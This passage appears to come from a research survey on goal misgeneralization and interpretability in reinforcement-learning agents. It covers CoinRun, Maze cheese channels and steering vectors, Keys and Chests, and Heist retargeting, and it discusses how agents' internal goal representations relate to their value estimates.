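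The CoinRun agents in the other studies were trained with PPO, which has no term that trains a network to predict the immediate reward, and the actor doesn't consult a reward prediction when it plays. The nearest equivalent is the critic, but the actor and critic learned different proxies, and Langosco and colleagues found that a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also trained PPO agents on CoinRun, and their results suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. Filan's networks do respond to the coin, so a network trained to predict the reward can evidently learn quite different things from an agent trained to collect it.

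The conclusion applies better to systems that act on a learned reward. Model-based agents like those in *DreamSmooth* plan or train with their own reward predictor. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent for CoinRun levels where the coin had been moved. It produced two hypotheses about the reward, and after a person chose between them, it trained for 100,000 steps on the altered levels with its own estimate as the only reward.

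Companies also train language models against reward models that score their replies. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten such models to score every possible one-token reply to a prompt, looking for the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. They found large differences between models trained for similar purposes. Unlike optimized images, every candidate in this search is a reply that a language model could give. A newer library, *reward-lens* (2026), splits a reward model's score among its internal components, using the weights of the final layer, which outputs the score.

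For an agent that acts on a learned reward, a wrong prediction matters only if it changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Potential shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but it can't explain the predictions for noise. On a step that leaves the screen unchanged, shaping adds γΦ − Φ, which is −0.001Φ at a discount of 0.999. The 40-pass network predicted a reward of 70.5 for a repeated noise image, so Φ would have to be about −70,000. By this network's predictions, an agent that could stay on such a screen would do better than one that took the coin.

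In CoinRun, no action produces noise. The prediction for a coin touched from below is a bigger problem in practice, because a coin moved to a random place can end up above the character's path. An agent trained on this network's output would then get almost no reward for jumping up to take it.

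## Goal features in maze and key-collecting agents

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin may have had no usable internal signal for it. In Procgen's Maze, however, researchers found an agent's internal signal for the rewarded object and used it to steer the agent.

The agent controls a mouse in a maze with one piece of cheese. The only reward is 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the level. Unlike in CoinRun, the agent sees the whole level at every step. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares.

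### An agent with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents on 100,000 mazes each. For one agent, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and this agent went to the corner even when the cheese was later placed somewhere else. For the others, the cheese was at a random place in a square region around that corner. The larger the region, the more often an agent reached cheese outside it, but agents still used the location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

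Another version of the game removed the location cue by putting the goal, a yellow diagonal line, in random places during training. The agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape.

Mini and colleagues studied the agent trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top right corner. To find out what the choice depends on, the researchers collected mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. In the 5,239 of these mazes with the cheese outside its training region, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

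In 82.4% of held-out mazes, three distances correctly predicted whether the agent went to the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these was longer.

The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is surprising, because discounting depends on the number of steps. Two pieces of cheese that are equally many steps away are worth the same, however close they look on the screen. But the evidence for this effect is weak. Accuracy fell only to 81.7% without this distance, compared with 75.9% without the distance from the cheese to the corner. The researchers had also discarded three other distances because their estimated effects changed sign from one random sample of mazes to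 the next. Those distances were closely correlated with the ones they kept, which makes the effects hard to separate, just as it is hard to divide credit between a coin and the wall beside it.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of positions. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze, the positive activations in channel 55 moved with it. They looked through the layer and found ten more channels that did the same. Setting channel 55 to zero made the agent slightly less likely to go to the cheese and had little other effect.

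They then tested whether the eleven channels carry only the location of the cheese by replacing the channels' activations in one maze with those from another. If the walls of the other maze don't matter, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in different places, the agent should act as though its cheese were at the location from the other maze.

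Over 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Even if the channels encoded the cheese's location perfectly, the first figure would be well below 100%, because both locations may lie along the same branch, or the agent may ignore both. But if the channels encoded only the cheese's location, the second figure would be close to zero, so they must also carry some other information about the maze.

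The researchers got weaker results with a broader measure, the change in action probabilities averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. They repeated the test with 11 randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the location of the cheese makes a difference only for the cheese channels. However, 0.88 of the 1.26 points appear even when the cheese hasn't moved. Mini and colleagues suspect that the channels they picked have a large influence on actions in general. The average over the whole maze also doesn't show where the changes happen. A corridor has only one sensible direction, so a swap that reverses the choice at a single fork barely affects the average.

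### Redirecting the agent with one activation

If a positive activation in channel 55 marks the cheese, a positive activation at another position should act like cheese there. To test this, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. This edit leaves the network's parameters unchanged, unlike the weight edit that hid saws from the CoinRun agent. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position, although the edit changed only one of 32,768 activations.

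To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, aimed the agent at each square of a maze in turn, and computed

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the agent gives to the n actions on the direct route to the square. The nth root makes near and far squares comparable. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average of P was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

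These figures are not success rates. An agent that is certain of 19 steps but takes the correct turn at the only fork 1% of the time still has P = 0.01^(1/20) = 0.79 for that route. A high average can therefore include many squares that the agent almost never reaches. Comparing the edited agent with the unedited one is more informative. The edits raised P for squares at every distance from the route to the top right corner, although squares far from that route remained hard to target.

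Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Everything the later layers receive passes through this layer, so the rest of the cheese signal must be in the other 117 channels, or in patterns that raising one activation per channel doesn't reproduce.

After Mini and colleagues first published these results as a forum post, one reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only record where the cheese is. One reply was that "motivation" means the part of the network that draws the mouse to a place, and that this place moves with the cheese when there is one. Editing the channel can't show which view is right, because the mouse should go to a false cheese location on either view. The distinction matters for the value estimate, because the critic can't determine how much the cheese is worth from its location alone.

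### Steering vectors

Mini and colleagues also changed the agent's behaviour without choosing any channels. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse on its starting square, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

c = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)

They call c the cheese vector. It has one entry for each of the layer's 32,768 activations. At every later step in that maze, they added αc to the activations, with α = −1 to subtract the vector and α = +1 to add it. Researchers use "steering vector" for any fixed list of numbers added to a network's activations in this way.

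On the starting square, subtracting c restores the activations for a maze without cheese, so the vector is tested only once the mouse has moved. Suppose a layer has two activations, which at the start are (4, 1) with cheese and (1, 1) without it, so c = (3, 0). A few steps later, the activations are (5, 2) with cheese and would be (1.5, 2) without it. Subtracting c gives (2, 2), which is close to the activations without cheese but not the same.

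In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made its behaviour incoherent, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the network. Adding the cheese vector did not affect the agent's choice. A likely explanation is that subtraction hides the cheese at one location, while addition signals cheese the network already detects. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese, but in a few it did not.

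The cheese vector also worked in other mazes, but only when the cheese was within about two squares of where it was in the original maze. Hilton and colleagues' weight edit affects a saw wherever it appears, but the cheese vector has separate entries for each position, so a similar vector for a saw would stop working when the saw moved across the screen.

To make a vector for the corner, the researchers altered a maze so that its open squares reached further towards the top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered maze. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects appeared.

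### Other views of the same agent

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examined the Maze agent with activation maps, saliency maps and clustering. In the first layer, individual channels responded to walls, paths and corners, but none picked out the mouse or the cheese. Trim and Grayston then clustered the positions in the layer by their activations across all 64 channels, and some clusters corresponded to the mouse and the cheese. The first layer therefore distinguishes the cheese from its surroundings, but only through a combination of channels.

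*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) tested how many activations a linear probe needs at different depths to tell whether a maze without inner walls contains cheese. After the first residual block it needed more than 100, and after the second more than 50. In the layer that contains channel 55, one activation was enough, which fits the finding that individual channels there track the cheese. Clustering was less useful at this depth, where Trim and Grayston's automatic method put most positions into one large group and each of the rest into a group of its own.

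Trim and Grayston's saliency maps cover only a few hand-made mazes. With no cheese, the agent moved towards the top right. In another maze, where the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top right boundary, the cheese stood out on the map but the mouse moved away from it. To test whether the agent was using the corner as a stopping point on the way to the cheese, they placed the mouse in the corner and the cheese at the bottom left. The probability of moving left, towards the cheese, was below 10%, which counts against that idea. Even when the cheese stands out on the map, it doesn't necessarily attract the mouse, because a saliency map shows which pixels influence an output but not which action they favour.

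### Keys that pay nothing

While the proxy in Maze is a place, an agent in a game with several kinds of object can also learn to pursue an object that never gives a reward but is usually needed to get one. Langosco and colleagues tested this with Keys and Chests, a game that they made by modifying Procgen's Heist. The agent collects keys and uses one up each time it opens a chest, and only opening a chest gives a reward.

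The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it also spent the rest of the level trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is carrying, while chests remained closed. Its average reward in the test levels was much lower than in training.

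The training levels explain why an agent might learn to pursue keys. The number of chests an agent can open is the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests. The table assigns each chest a value of 1 and omits discounting for simplicity.

| Level | Most chests it can open | Loss from removing a key | Loss from removing a chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 keys, 6 chests | 3 | 1 | 0 |
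| Test: 6 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Keys are scarcer than chests in the training levels, so removing a key means the agent opens one fewer chest, while removing a chest does not change its reward. An accurate critic would therefore be more sensitive to the number of keys than to the number of chests, even though only chests give a reward. Feature attribution could correctly give most of the credit to keys and so fail to identify the source of the reward. In this game, the critic would become wrong only when keys were no longer scarce.

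### Several targets in the same channels

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied how a network chooses between targets in the original Heist. A level has up to three locks, and the agent has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order to open them and reach a gem, the only source of reward. The student trained an agent with PPO for about 800 million steps, using a network with five convolutional layers modelled on Hilton and colleagues' design. The agent's average reward was 9.99 out of 10. Training needed an unlimited supply of levels because the small network did not learn the game from the usual 200 to 500.

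The main test level was a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first about 93% of the time. In ordinary levels, the agent needs every key it sees, so it did not have to learn to tell useful keys from useless ones during training.

To find out how the network represents its targets, the student recorded the agent walking through a T-shaped maze. At each step, the student also ran the network on three copies of the screen, each with a different object at the target location. The same channels were active for all four objects, but their average activation differed between objects. These averages rose and fell together during the walk, with a correlation of 0.956 in the third block's layer (3a) and 0.931 in the fourth's (4a). Much of this correlation would arise in any network, because the four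 screens were identical except for one object. The constant gap between the averages is better evidence that activation level encodes the target.

If the level of activation matters, then raising or lowering every activation in a layer by the same amount might change the target. The student tried a range of offsets in the cross maze, with these results:

| Layer | Offset | Object the agent took first |
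|---|---|---|
| 4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| 4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| 4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| 2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| 2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

The agent still found its way through the maze in most trials. The gem was the hardest target to select, with a best result of 50% from an offset in the first layer. There is no simple rule for which offset selects which object, so researchers have to find the right values by trial and error. The red key, for example, required a positive offset in layer 2a and a negative one in layer 4a.

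The student proposes that negative activations mark the areas the agent still has to visit. In one channel of layer 4a, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 at the end, with a jump whenever the agent collected an object. Adding a positive offset would then imitate a later stage of the level, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The student acknowledges that this doesn't explain why a negative offset led to the red key.

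A more direct test was to set the activations in three arms of the cross maze to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, whichever objects the zeroed arms contained. Changing 13 of the 32 channels was enough. The edit therefore controls where the agent goes, but the network could produce this result without distinguishing the objects.

How the negative activations have this effect is less clear. A ReLU would turn both −12.6 and 0 into 0, so the next layer would receive the same input. In the Maze agent, negative values can bypass the ReLU through a residual connection, but Hilton and colleagues' design has no such connections. Either another operation, such as pooling, comes before the ReLU, or the edit works by removing positive activations in the same regions.

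Probes on the Heist network suggest that the convolutional layers represent the current target and the dense layers turn it into a movement. Probes on layer 3a identified the target 99.3% of the time and the direction of the next move 63.6% of the time. By the second dense layer, accuracy had dropped to 76.8% for the target and risen slightly to 67.3% for the direction. All the detailed results come from one saved copy of the network, and the roles of individual channels changed during training.

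### Sparse autoencoders and a larger agent

Shared channels might simply be mixtures of separate features. Sparse autoencoders can sometimes separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a list of activations a as a longer list f, most of which should be zero, and then rebuilds a from it:

f = ReLU(Ea + b), â = Df + d

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and d to minimise

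‖a − â‖² + μ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second keeps f sparse, and μ sets the balance between them. If the Heist network had separate features for the blue key and the gem, they might appear as separate entries of f.

The student trained five autoencoders on each of layers 3a and 4a, with f four times as long as a. With the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones, the agent kept 102% of its performance for layer 3a and 99.6% for layer 4a. But like the original channels, the entries of f responded to several objects at different levels, and raising one entry at a single place could draw the agent to different objects, depending on how far it was raised. The student concluded that the network really does use the same channels for several objects, and that this is not a result of mixing.

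This conclusion depends on how strongly μ enforced sparsity. An autoencoder can rebuild 32 channels perfectly by copying each one into two entries, one for positive values and one for negative. This takes 64 entries, and f had 128. An autoencoder that had mostly copied the channels would perform well and show the same shared responses, even if a sparser one could have separated the objects.

Another, more basic weakness of raising single channels or entries of f is that most of the edits that redirected the agent used values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. These edits show that the agent can be redirected, but not necessarily how the network normally selects a target. The student considers the experiment with the zeroed arms stronger because zero is within the normal range.

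Retargeting was less successful in a more complex game. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt on a 5-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researcher used probes to look for representations of intermediate goals and tried to redirect the agent through them, with little success. Retraining a small subset of the weights worked better and could change which rewards the agent pursued. The researcher concludes that the agent has reflexes that can be at least partly redirected, but no long-term planning that can be redirected.

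### What the cheese or a key adds to the value estimate

The experiments on Maze and Heist measured which way the agent moved or which object it took, but not how much the cheese or a key adds to the value estimate. Mini and colleagues said in their first post that a comparison of the network's value and action outputs was still to come, but the experiments in their later paper are about actions. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic with and without the rewarded object only in CoinRun.

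*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* comes closest to a measurement in Maze. It compared the network's activations with and without cheese, for different distances between the mouse and the cheese. The difference was largest in the last shared layer. It peaked when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly disappeared when it was four squares away diagonally. The post takes this as a sign that the layer encodes the value of being near the cheese, because the critic's output is computed from that layer.

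The layer also feeds the action outputs, though, so the change might affect only those. The critic's output is a weighted sum of the layer's activations h, V = w·h + b, and therefore

V(with cheese) − V(without cheese) = w · (h(with cheese) − h(without cheese))

The study measured the size of the difference in h, but the effect on the value estimate also depends on the direction of the difference. Suppose the layer has two units and the cheese changes them by (3, 0). If the critic's weights are (0, 0.2), the value estimate doesn't change, however much the first unit changes. Multiplying the recorded differences by the critic's weights would show how much the cheese changes the value estimate, without new experiments on the agent.

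The rules of the two games also determine what the result should be if the critic is accurate. The table compares this with the result for a critic that follows a proxy.

| Change to the screen | Accurate critic | Critic that follows a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cheese from a maze | Falls to 0 | Hardly changes if it values the corner |
| Remove a key that the agent needs in Heist | Falls to 0 | Falls if it values keys |
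| Remove the blue key from the maze without locks | Rises slightly | Falls if it values keys |

The slight rise in the last row occurs because the agent usually takes the blue key first, so removing the key saves a detour. With a discount of 0.999, a detour of 20 steps reduces the value of the gem by 2%. This last test would distinguish a critic that assigns value to keys for opening locks from one that assigns value to them wherever they appear.

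In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* (2024), Dumas, Laurito and colleagues searched the activations of PPO agents playing Pong for directions that behave like a value estimate, using a method that needs no labelled examples. They had some success in the late layers of the critic, but in the policy network they could find such directions only by training on known values. The critic's estimate barely changed until the ball had passed the agent, so there was little variation in value for the method to find.
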